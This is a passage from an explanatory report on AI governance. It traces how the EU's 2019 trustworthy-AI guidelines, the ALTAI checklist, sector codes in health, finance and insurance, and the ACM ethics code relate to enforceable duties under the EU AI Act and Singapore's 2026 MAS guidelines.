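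- **Accountability:** someone is responsible for the system and its results, and people it treats unjustly can obtain redress.

None of these is precise enough to serve as an audit criterion. Gasparotti and Hoffmann point out, for example, that the group did not say when a bias is "unfair" or how much discretion a human supervisor should have. The group also asked for safety in proportion to risk but set no standard, which they think encourages companies to play down their risks so that they can meet minimal standards of their own. They also find "societal well-being" unclear. If software interviews job candidates more fairly than human resources managers do, but some of the managers lose their jobs, it is not clear whether well-being has risen or fallen.

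### What the group asked for under accountability

The group divided accountability into four parts, beginning with auditability. An organisation should enable others to assess its algorithms, data and design processes, for example by keeping logs and recording where its training data came from. The group also wrote that independent auditors should be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights, including safety-critical ones.

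This is a requirement to be ready for an audit. The group did not say that anyone must carry one out, who would choose and pay the auditor, or what should happen after a bad result. It wrote that evaluations by internal and external auditors, and access to the reports, can contribute to trustworthiness, but it did not require anyone to publish the reports.

The group also conceded that information about business models and intellectual property need not always be "openly available". Read literally, this means only that companies need not publish this information, and an auditor could still see it under a confidentiality agreement. But Gasparotti and Hoffmann summarise the requirement as auditability without any need to disclose proprietary information, and recommend avoiding such disclosure as far as possible. Under this broader reading, a company could give an auditor only black-box access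 and still call its system auditable.

The second part concerns negative impacts. Organisations should identify, document and minimise the harm their systems might do, in proportion to the risk, and should protect whistleblowers, trade unions and others who report legitimate concerns. Their reports could reveal problems that an auditor would miss. For example, a nurse might notice that colleagues always click past a warning.

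The third part is about trade-offs between the requirements. A bank might have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose refusals it can explain to customers. The group wanted the organisation to identify the interests at stake, give reasons for its choice, record them and keep the choice under review. If no option is ethically acceptable, the organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form. An auditor can check whether a record exists and whether the reasons match the evidence the bank had at the time. It is harder to audit whether the choice was acceptable, because the bank decides what counts as acceptable.

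The last part is redress, which means that people should have an accessible way to get a system's unjust adverse effects put right. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) illustrated how remedies can differ. If a system misreads a medicine claim and wrongly refuses to reimburse a patient, money may be enough, but someone who has suffered discrimination may need an explanation and an apology at least as much. Because the guidelines are voluntary, a patient cannot enforce them and has to rely on the law or the insurer's goodwill.

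The group described only half of an accountability relation as Bovens defines it. It set out what an organisation should be able to explain, but named no forum that could demand the explanation and no consequence for refusing. The draft had promised a way for organisations to formally endorse the guidelines. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that, as of July 2020, companies had no formal way to signal that they followed the group's checklist.

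### The assessment list

To make the requirements usable, the group added a list of questions for developers and for organisations that use AI. The Commission trialled the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Participants could fill in questionnaires or send examples of good practice, and the group also drew on fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* reports over 350 participants. The group published the revised list, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020 as a document and an interactive web tool.

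*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, is for self-assessment. It recommends that a mixed team of designers, data scientists, lawyers, managers and front-line staff work through the list, and lets organisations choose the relevant questions and add their own. The group states that it offers no guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements.

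Most of the questions are about whether the organisation has done something. One, under technical robustness, is whether it has "a proper procedure" for handling results with a low confidence score. Suppose a hospital uses software that rates emergency patients by urgency and gives each rating a confidence score. If the hospital requires a nurse to reassess any patient whose confidence score is below 70%, it can truthfully answer yes.

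The answer shows that the hospital has thought about the problem and adopted a rule, but not that anyone follows it. If 100 patients a week score below 70% and busy nurses reassess only 60 of them, the answer is still yes. The answer also does not show that the reassessments are useful. Nurses who see the software's rating first may just agree with it, a danger that ALTAI covers in a separate question about over-reliance.

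The rule may also have nurses reassess the wrong patients. Suppose the software rates 20 seriously ill people as non-urgent, and 15 of them have scores above 70%. Even if the nurses reassessed every low-scoring patient perfectly, they would catch only the other five. Someone has to compare the ratings with what later happened to the patients, such as how many of those rated non-urgent ended up in intensive care, because the hospital cannot discover this problem from its procedure.

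An auditor could turn the question into criteria. For example, the criteria could require nurses to reassess at least 95% of low-scoring patients within ten minutes, without first seeing the software's rating, and require the hospital to check every month how many seriously ill patients had high scores but non-urgent ratings. The auditor could then test the first two conditions against time-stamped records and the third against the monthly reports. Someone with medical knowledge would still have to choose the 95% and ten-minute thresholds and decide how many missed patients are too many.

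ALTAI also includes a question on whether independent third parties can audit the system. Our hospital could answer yes if its contract with the software's supplier gave auditors access, even if nobody had ever audited the system. Another question is whether the organisation has planned for outside guidance or third-party auditing, so the hospital could answer yes if it had planned only for an outside ethics adviser.

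The questions are more useful to people who want to find problems in their own systems. A hospital that answers no learns something it can act on. A no is also usually better evidence than a yes, because the hospital gains nothing by making it up.

### Metzinger and the missing red lines

Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" as soon as they appeared, in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that pass themselves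 off as human.

According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account, saying that the head of Digitaleurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft, had made sure the term was removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

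Metzinger saw this as part of a wider practice, "ethics washing". In his slides, he defined it as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He accused governments of it as well as companies.

The public draft makes it possible to check some of this.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Five, including "do good" | Four, without "do good" |
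| Requirements | Ten | Seven, with societal and environmental well-being added and others merged |
| Accountability | A short paragraph, mostly on compensation and apology | Auditability, negative impacts, trade-offs and redress |
| Conflicts between principles | No set way to resolve them | Give reasons and keep records; do not proceed if no option is acceptable |
| Government scoring of citizens | One passage says "never"; another only sets conditions | The "never" has gone; a conditional warning remains |
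| Long-term risks | A subsection with examples such as conscious AI | A short passage, with the examples in a footnote |

The change on citizen scoring supports Metzinger, since the High-Level Expert Group on AI dropped a flat prohibition and kept a warning with exceptions. But the group had already removed most of the red lines by December. It had put scoring, covert AI, face recognition and autonomous weapons under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", and admitted that its members disagreed about how serious the concerns were. On weapons, it backed the European Parliament's call for a common binding position, but also noted that such weapons might reduce collateral damage. The evidence that industry was responsible for the earlier softening therefore comes from the recollections of members who lost the argument. Their account is plausible, because the group was aiming for consensus,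 and companies and their associations held half the seats, more than enough to block it.

Industry influence does not explain every cut. Klöver and Fanta report that two ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the group kept the concerns about long-term risks. Bergmann, who helped draw up the red lines, worked for a company. The accountability requirement also became more demanding between the draft and the final text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry weakened everything it could.

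The final text excludes human dignity from any balancing against other rights, as Gasparotti and Hoffmann point out, so Metzinger went slightly too far when he also said that no non-negotiable principles were left. But a company can accept that dignity is absolute and still deny that its face recognition system violates it. A ban on a particular use leaves much less room for argument and is much easier to audit. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) quotes Metzinger's more careful complaint that the abstract principles were acceptable but the substance had been destroyed in the concrete applications and case studies. The draft had indeed promised worked examples of the assessment list for particular uses, and the final version did not include them.

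It is harder to tell whether the guidelines delayed regulation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of possible laws in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would not be ready in time. This delayed the discussion, whether or not anyone intended it to. But the group had written in its draft that the guidelines were neither a substitute for regulation nor meant to deter it, and its second task was to recommend policy.

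### The case for the guidelines

Even Metzinger called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject" and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable. He regarded them as a good first step and wanted universities and civil society to take over the discussion. He told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, that the basic European idea was right. In his view, trustworthiness could give European products an advantage if people could not trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds.

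He also objected to the word "trustworthy", arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that an untrustworthy company with reliable AI can behave badly more effectively. The group had partly anticipated this objection in its draft, where it wrote that trust in AI includes trust in the people who build and use it, in the rules that govern it and in the way businesses are run. Several of the seven requirements, especially accountability, apply more to organisations than to software.

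The strongest defence of the guidelines is that they gave people a shared vocabulary for more exact rules. Gasparotti and Hoffmann thought them too general to implement directly but saw them as a comprehensive framework for more precise guidance, for example in a single sector. A health regulator could put the nurse's ten-minute limit under the heading "human oversight". *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), an insider's account by the coordinator of the group's work, likewise presents the guidelines as a stage in the continuing development of a suitable system of governance.

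The guidelines' vocabulary spread, but its meaning remained unsettled. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, finds that trust gained particular attention in the field after the guidelines appeared, but that its meaning there was less clear. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the group responded to the Commission's first policy paper on regulating AI, published in February 2020. They were glad that the Commission had kept the ideal of trustworthiness, but thought the paper made far fewer strong points than they would have liked. When EU lawmakers wrote the AI Act, they could reuse headings such as human oversight, transparency and robustness, but they still had to decide what each one would require and of whom.

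## Industry codes and whether they change conduct

General guidelines leave most of the detail to whoever applies them, and industry codes are meant to supply it. Fairness, one of the European expert group's seven requirements, raises different questions in different industries. A hospital buying software to spot skin cancer needs to know whether it misses more tumours on dark skin than on light skin. A bank needs to know whether its credit model may use an applicant's address, and how large a gap in refusal rates between two groups it can justify. The people best placed to answer these questions usually work in the industry or regulate it.

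Organisations also have less practical reasons for adopting codes. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, cite earlier research suggesting that a code gives employees a reason to refuse an unethical order, but also helps an organisation look ethical. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, adds that when AI companies publicly commit to principles, they give policymakers a reason not to regulate them.

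### Codes in health, finance and insurance

The broadest code in health comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. It published six ethical principles for AI in 2021, and in January 2024 it added guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in text, images and other kinds of data. WHO recommends that governments require independent audits once such a model is widely used in health care, with results published and broken down by characteristics such as age, race or disability. This goes further than the European group, which asked only for readiness to be audited. However, developers can ignore WHO's recommendation until a government acts on it.

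Device regulators from the United States, the EU, Japan and elsewhere coordinate their rules through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which issued ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. One is that a device's test data should be independent of its training data. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 chest X-rays, five from each of 2,000 patients, and sets aside a random 20% of the images for testing. For 99.8% of the test images, the training data will include another X-ray of the same patient. The software may then score well by recognising a patient's ribs or pacemaker, and do worse on patients who weren't in the training data. The manufacturer can prevent this by dividing the data by patient, and an auditor can check by comparing the patient IDs in the training and test sets.

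In finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, began with principles and later moved towards supervision. In 2018 it published 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). The committee that helped develop them included representatives of the banks DBS and OCBC and the insurer Allianz, according to Finextra, a financial technology news site. The first, reprinted in FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, is that AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups "unless these decisions can be justified". A bank that refuses loans to 30% of one group and 20% of another would need a reason, such as a difference in default rates. The principle sets no standard for how strong the reason must be. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *Principles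 to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency*, describes FEAT as principles for firms "to consider".

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued more detailed guidelines on managing AI risks. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, and make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing the risks. Firms also remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

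MAS published the draft guidelines for consultation in November 2025. According to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, MAS expected each institution to keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory of its AI and to rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relied on it. The inventory requirement is easy to audit because a supervisor who finds an unlisted chatbot giving customers investment advice can call that a failure without having to define fairness.

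According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and others developed the risk management toolkit that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published in March 2026. Firms that run AI systems are likely to know which controls are workable, but they also have an interest in recommending what they already do.

In the United States, insurance is regulated mainly by the states. In December 2023 the state regulators' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Roughly half the states have since issued it, some with changes. The commissioners expect every insurer to have a written programme for governing AI that makes or supports decisions such as setting prices and handling claims. For software bought from vendors, they suggest contract terms that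 let the insurer audit the vendor or see another auditor's report, and that require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries.

Insurers routinely charge people different prices, so the commissioners could not just demand equal treatment. State laws forbid unfair discrimination, which broadly means differences in price or cover that expected costs do not justify. The bulletin is a reminder that these laws still apply when software makes the decision.

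### Who can enforce the codes

None of these documents is a law, but the consequences of ignoring them vary a great deal.

| Document | Who checks | What ignoring it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance | Nobody, unless a government adopts it | Nothing directly |
| Good machine learning practice | National regulators or the bodies they authorise, when they review a device | Demands for more data, delay or refusal of permission to sell |
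| FEAT principles, 2018 | Mainly the firm itself | No penalty |
| MAS risk guidelines, 2026 | MAS supervisors | A worse risk assessment and orders to fix the problem |
| US insurance bulletin | Insurance departments in states that have issued it | An investigation; fines or loss of a licence if the insurer has broken insurance law |

A firm that ignores guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) commits no criminal offence and faces no civil penalty, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *Consequences of regulatory breach*. However, the firm's record of following them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk, and MAS can require it to take further measures, which can be expensive. After DBS's online banking failed repeatedly in 2023, MAS barred the bank from making non-essential IT changes for six months and made it hold extra capital. The case was not about AI, but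 it gave DBS good reason to take MAS's advice seriously.

Contracts can extend a code to companies that no sector regulator supervises. A vendor that sells fraud-detection software to insurers may not need an insurance licence, but it will probably accept an audit clause if enough of its customers insist on one. A small insurer that wants to use a leading AI company's model has much less bargaining power and may have to accept the standard terms.

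These cases suggest that a code binds a firm when someone can use it to withhold something the firm needs, such as a licence, a contract or a supervisor's approval. But the table lists only powers, which their holders may not use. Gujarat's pollution auditors could lose their certification for filing false reports, but many filed them anyway. It is too early to look for results from Singapore's new guidelines, because the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle and on firms' capabilities a year later.

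### The ACM experiment

Software developers have a code of ethics with very little enforcement. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, revised its code in 2018. The revisers replaced "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles" because they saw the code as aspirational guidance, according to an article in the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM. They also made clear that almost all of the code applies to computing professionals who are not members. ACM can expel a member for a breach, but Mittelstadt points out that developers in most countries need no licence, so an expelled member can keep working.

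McNamara and colleagues tested whether reading the ACM code changes what developers say they would do. They recruited 63 software engineering students, who received extra course credit, and 105 professionals in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with the full text on a separate page.

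All the participants then considered eleven dilemmas, more than half of them adapted from questions developers had posted online. The topics included collecting users' data, reporting wrongdoing and being honest with a customer. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between participants who saw the ACM code and those who did not on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal and involved software that evades official tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code said they would write the software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not. Researcher Emerson Murphy-Hill still considered it admirable for ACM to maintain a code, according to a press release from the team's university, NC State (2018).

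The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. On the Volkswagen question, 43% of the professionals who saw the code were willing to write the software, compared with 38% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24. A code that led one developer in ten to refuse would be well worth having, but a study this small could easily miss that effect.

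The control group had read that the company had high standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general statement about ethics. If that statement made people more careful, the experiment would understate the effect of introducing a code at a company that never mentions ethics. The researchers checked whether the students, but not the professionals, had looked at the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page. Excluding the two students who had done neither made no difference.

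The greatest weakness is that the participants had nothing at stake. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, and that real dilemmas rarely offer only two options. A developer at work may have a deadline and a manager who wants the software finished. This pressure could make a code even less effective, or more useful if the developer could point to it when refusing. The fictional company had no ethics officer and punished nobody, so the experiment cannot show what an enforced code would do.

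An unplanned finding was that none of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story would write the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories of real consequences may influence developers more than principles do. However, the researchers did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

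Research on codes in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt reads the literature more pessimistically, and he and McNamara and colleagues cite the same 1996 study on opposite sides. He gives most weight to a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This fits the pattern in the three sectors, although companies that enforce their codes may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

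### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that the resemblance between AI principles and those of medical ethics was misleading, because medical principles depend on institutions that AI development lacks. He was responding to widespread optimism about AI principles. At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or similar statements by 2019, and a review had found many of them converging on a set much like the four classic principles of medical ethics. The European group's four principles followed the same model.

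One difference between medicine and AI development is that a doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, and the doctor has a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company's main duty is to its shareholders, and the people assessed with its software may not be its customers.

Medicine also has a long professional history, and its codes changed after abuses such as Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee study in the United States, so doctors can compare new conduct with those abuses. AI developers come from many disciplines, often work in large teams, and may never learn whom their design decisions have harmed.

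Medicine also has proven ways of turning principles into decisions, including ethics committees and many earlier cases. AI researchers have proposed many methods for building values into technology, but have tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not guarantee agreement on the rules derived from it. Two banks may both endorse fairness but disagree about whether equal error rates across groups matter more than equally reliable loan refusals.

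The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, and an injured patient can sue. Mittelstadt found few comparable mechanisms for AI outside areas such as data protection, so a developer could improve its reputation by signing a vague code without risking a penalty for breaking it.

The three sectors support only part of this argument. Banks do not share an aim with borrowers, nor do insurers with claimants, yet regulators can still make both industries follow rules. Mittelstadt himself observes that drug companies and private hospitals also seek profit, and that strict regulation protects patients from the results. Shared aims therefore seem less important than he suggests, as long as someone can hold firms to account.

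A sector's existing institutions can also partly make up for AI's short history. According to Bird & Bird, MAS built its guidelines on earlier frameworks for technology risk, outsourcing and the statistical models that banks use. Its supervisors can make demands of the banks that use AI software, so they do not have to wait for AI development to become a profession.

Mittelstadt's point about methods holds up better. Regulators can check whether test data are independent or an inventory is complete, but applying MAS's fairness principle still depends on what counts as a justification. Many of the newer demands avoid this problem by concentrating on procedure, so a bank could keep a complete inventory of its models even if those models were unfair, just as an insurer could have a well-written programme and still reject valid claims.

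Sector codes also do not cover AI outside regulated sectors. Device regulators review software sold for diagnosis, but generally not a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about chest pain. A company that sells hiring software usually needs no licence, and there is no equivalent of a medical board to complain to. The EU's code for general-purpose models covers some of the developers that sector regulators do not.

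Mittelstadt proposed independent ethical audits and binding accountability within sectors and organisations to address such gaps. He also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build face recognition for the police. A licence would give a code of ethics the backing that the ACM's code lacks. But he recognised that it would be hard to license people with such different jobs, and warned that professional codes can shift the blame for a harmful business model onto individual employees. A company may replace a developer who refuses to build a cheating device, so penalising the company would often be more effective.

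### How voluntary rules harden

The main reply to Mittelstadt is that a code can start out weak and gain force later. He partly accepts this, writing that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to regulation with clear duties towards the people affected. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes Singapore's supervision of AI as "maturing". The 2018 principles were only for firms to consider, but the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) will take the 2026 guidelines into account when it assesses firms. MAS can also make guidance legally binding by issuing it as a notice, as it did in 2019 with parts of its cyber security advice.

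This process can also be slow. In Singapore, the last of the guidelines will take effect in October 2028, almost ten years after the FEAT principles appeared. It is also unclear whether the principles caused the later rules, since a regulator worried about new technology might have written them anyway. The early work probably helped by giving banks and supervisors a common vocabulary, much as the 2019 guidelines did for EU lawmakers. But it did little for customers whom a biased credit model turned down in the meantime.

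Courts and consumer regulators can make a voluntary promise binding without a new rule. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for deceiving the public if the company breaks its published commitments. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company accepted an order to stop misleading users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the order.

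A customer can enforce a promise in a contract. Families of elderly patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used an algorithm to cut off payment for the patients' care. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claim continue, because the insurer's documents described decisions by clinical staff and doctors. For this claim, the families could rely on what the insurer had told its customers about who would decide, and did not need a law on AI or a definition of fairness.

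The threat of a lawsuit can also make codes worse. A court can check whether a company kept a promise to have a doctor review every refusal, but it can check almost nothing in a pledge to "strive for fairness." A cautious lawyer will therefore recommend the vaguer wording unless a regulator or a large customer insists on the specific promise.

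## How EU law turned the guidelines into duties

Singapore's regulator gradually made a voluntary code more binding, whereas the EU passed a statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts this choice with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that make up most other regulators' initiatives. The 2019 guidelines still influenced the Act. According to *Recital 7*, the European Commission's copy of one of the Act's introductory statements, the rules for high-risk AI should take those guidelines into account.

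Most of the duties fall on the providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them and sell them under their own name, rather than on deployers, the organisations that use them. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and face recognition. A provider may conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must record its reasons and register the system. This exception never covers systems that profile people.

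### The seven requirements in the Act

The law's original text, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), contains something from each of the seven requirements, but in very different amounts.

| 2019 requirement | Duty for high-risk systems | What shrank or stayed voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Art. 14) | Wider protection of people's autonomy, apart from bans on some kinds of manipulation (Art. 5) |
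| Technical robustness and safety | Manage risks throughout the system's life (Art. 9); make it accurate, robust and secure (Art. 15) | Little, but the provider sets most of the thresholds |
| Privacy and data governance | Check the origin, quality and suitability of data (Art. 10) | Privacy, which the Act leaves to data protection law (Art. 2) |
| Transparency | Document the system (Art. 11), log its operation (Art. 12) and instruct deployers (Art. 13) | Explanations for the people affected, who can demand them only for some decisions (Art. 86) |
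| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Look for bias in the data and reduce it (Art. 10); make the system accessible to disabled people (Art. 16) | Diverse development teams and public participation in design (Art. 95) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty, though some deployers must assess effects on fundamental rights (Art. 27) | Almost everything else (Art. 95) |
| Accountability | Assign responsibilities (Art. 17), keep documents for ten years (Art. 18) and complete a conformity assessment (Art. 43) | Outside audits of most systems; compensation for people harmed |

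The Act is more precise than the guidelines mainly about who has to do what. For example, software that rates emergency patients by urgency is high-risk. The expert group's checklist included a question about over-reliance on such software, and the provider now has to design it so that nurses can remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much. The Act does not specify how many ratings the nurses should check.

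Many of the other duties are just as open to interpretation. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", accuracy must be "appropriate" and data must be "sufficiently representative". Providers must test their systems against measures and thresholds that they set in advance. An auditor can check whether a system meets these thresholds, but a provider that expects poor results can set them low.

Some of the red lines that Metzinger failed to get into the guidelines became law. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the rules, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions, law enforcement's use of real-time face recognition in public places. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because lawmakers excluded all military AI. The Act is therefore stricter than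 the guidelines on particular uses, even though it weakened some of their general requirements.

Environmental well-being lost the most force when the guidelines became law. The Commission must ask standards bodies for ways to reduce the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, and developers of general-purpose models must document the models' energy use. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, considers companies' duties meagre. A vendor of hiring software does not have to measure or reduce its electricity use. Vagueness cannot explain this omission, because electricity use is easier to measure than fairness, though it might explain why lawmakers left out "societal well-being".

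### Recital 27 and the voluntary codes

The Act refers to the guidelines by name in *Recital 27*. A recital explains a law's purpose and can help a court interpret it, but creates no duties. Lawmakers listed all seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" and explained each except accountability. They wrote that the principles should serve as a basis for codes of conduct, and encouraged companies, researchers and standards bodies to take them into account.

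Article 95 of the EU's AI Act provides for two kinds of voluntary codes of conduct. Under the first, providers of lower-risk systems adopt some of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. For example, the maker of a homework helper might promise to log its answers. The second is open to providers of any AI system and can cover energy use, inclusive design, effects on vulnerable people and elements of the 2019 guidelines.

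Codes of the second kind should have clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress, which could make them much easier to audit than the guidelines. For example, "We will use 20% less electricity per thousand answers by next December" is a good audit criterion, provided the company states its starting figure. But nobody has to adopt a code, and a single company may write its own. The Act sets no penalty for breaking one, although a company that advertises a promise and breaks it may violate consumer law.

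### Conformity assessment step by step

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The process has four main steps:

1. The provider establishes which rules apply, sets up a quality management system (written procedures for design, testing, data and staff responsibilities) and compiles the technical documentation.
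2. The provider or a notified body checks both against the Act.
3. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking that appears on many products sold in Europe, and enters most Annex III systems in an EU database. *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment* stresses that a system cannot go on sale before these formalities.
4. After the sale, the provider monitors the system, reports serious incidents and repeats the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment.

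Providers of most kinds of high-risk system in Annex III carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside audit. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who assesses which systems.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including education, hiring, credit and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1: biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
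| Products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body |

For biometric systems intended for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor takes the place of the notified body.

Under *Annex VI* of the European Union's AI Act, a provider that assesses itself must verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system does too, and check that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. The people who built the system may also carry out the assessment. Such an assessment would score 0 on the scale of auditor independence in *Who Audits Whom*.

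The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires a notified body to examine the quality management system and the documentation, then keep the provider under surveillance. The notified body can obtain the training and test data where relevant, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model only if other reasonable methods have failed. Most commissioned auditors get much less access. However, the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, as the manufacturer PIP did for its breast implants.

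The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changes this for a small group of systems. If a system needs outside assessment and comes under the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays, but the notified body acts for the Commission and can lose the job if it performs badly.

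The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III without a new act of parliament, but it has to consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work. Capacity is a serious constraint because an assessor who does not understand the system would mainly add cost.

### A hiring tool and a medical device

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The software is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. The exception for harmless systems does not apply, because ranking applicants by predicted performance is profiling. The company must look for risks, such as marking people down for career breaks, and examine its data for bias.

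Before testing, the company decides that women's selection rate must be at least 90% of men's. It tests the software on 2,000 CVs from each sex, and the software selects 400 men and 340 women. The women's rate is 85% of the men's, so the company has to improve the software. If the company had chosen 80%, the same software would have passed. The Act does not set a ratio. A public authority could argue that 80% was too low, but it would first have to examine this product.

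Once the company is satisfied with its self-assessment, it completes the formalities and starts selling the software, without an outsider having seen the results. The employer that buys the software must assign a competent person to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision, and can complain to the authority. The authority can demand the company's documents and logs, so someone independent may eventually read the records from the self-assessment.

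Suppose another company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. EU medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess such software, and that requirement makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The notified body checks compliance with both laws in one procedure, and the company can use one set of documents for both.

The company reports that the software finds 90% of cancers on both light and dark skin. The notified body asks for the numbers and learns that the test photographs included only 30 cancers on dark skin, of which the software found 27. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 73% to 98%. The notified body can require more evidence or test the software itself before deciding on a certificate. A company assessing its own product might have noticed the problem too, but it would have had a commercial reason to accept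 the 90%.

Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products, without a notified body, if they follow harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments confirm that manufacturers keep this option when they add AI, provided they have also applied standards or official specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Who writes the standards

The hiring company can use a harmonised standard to work out what "appropriate" means in practice. The Commission asks two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act. Their committees draft the text, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal if it is suitable. Anyone who follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not.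 Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their method is good enough.

The harmonised standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

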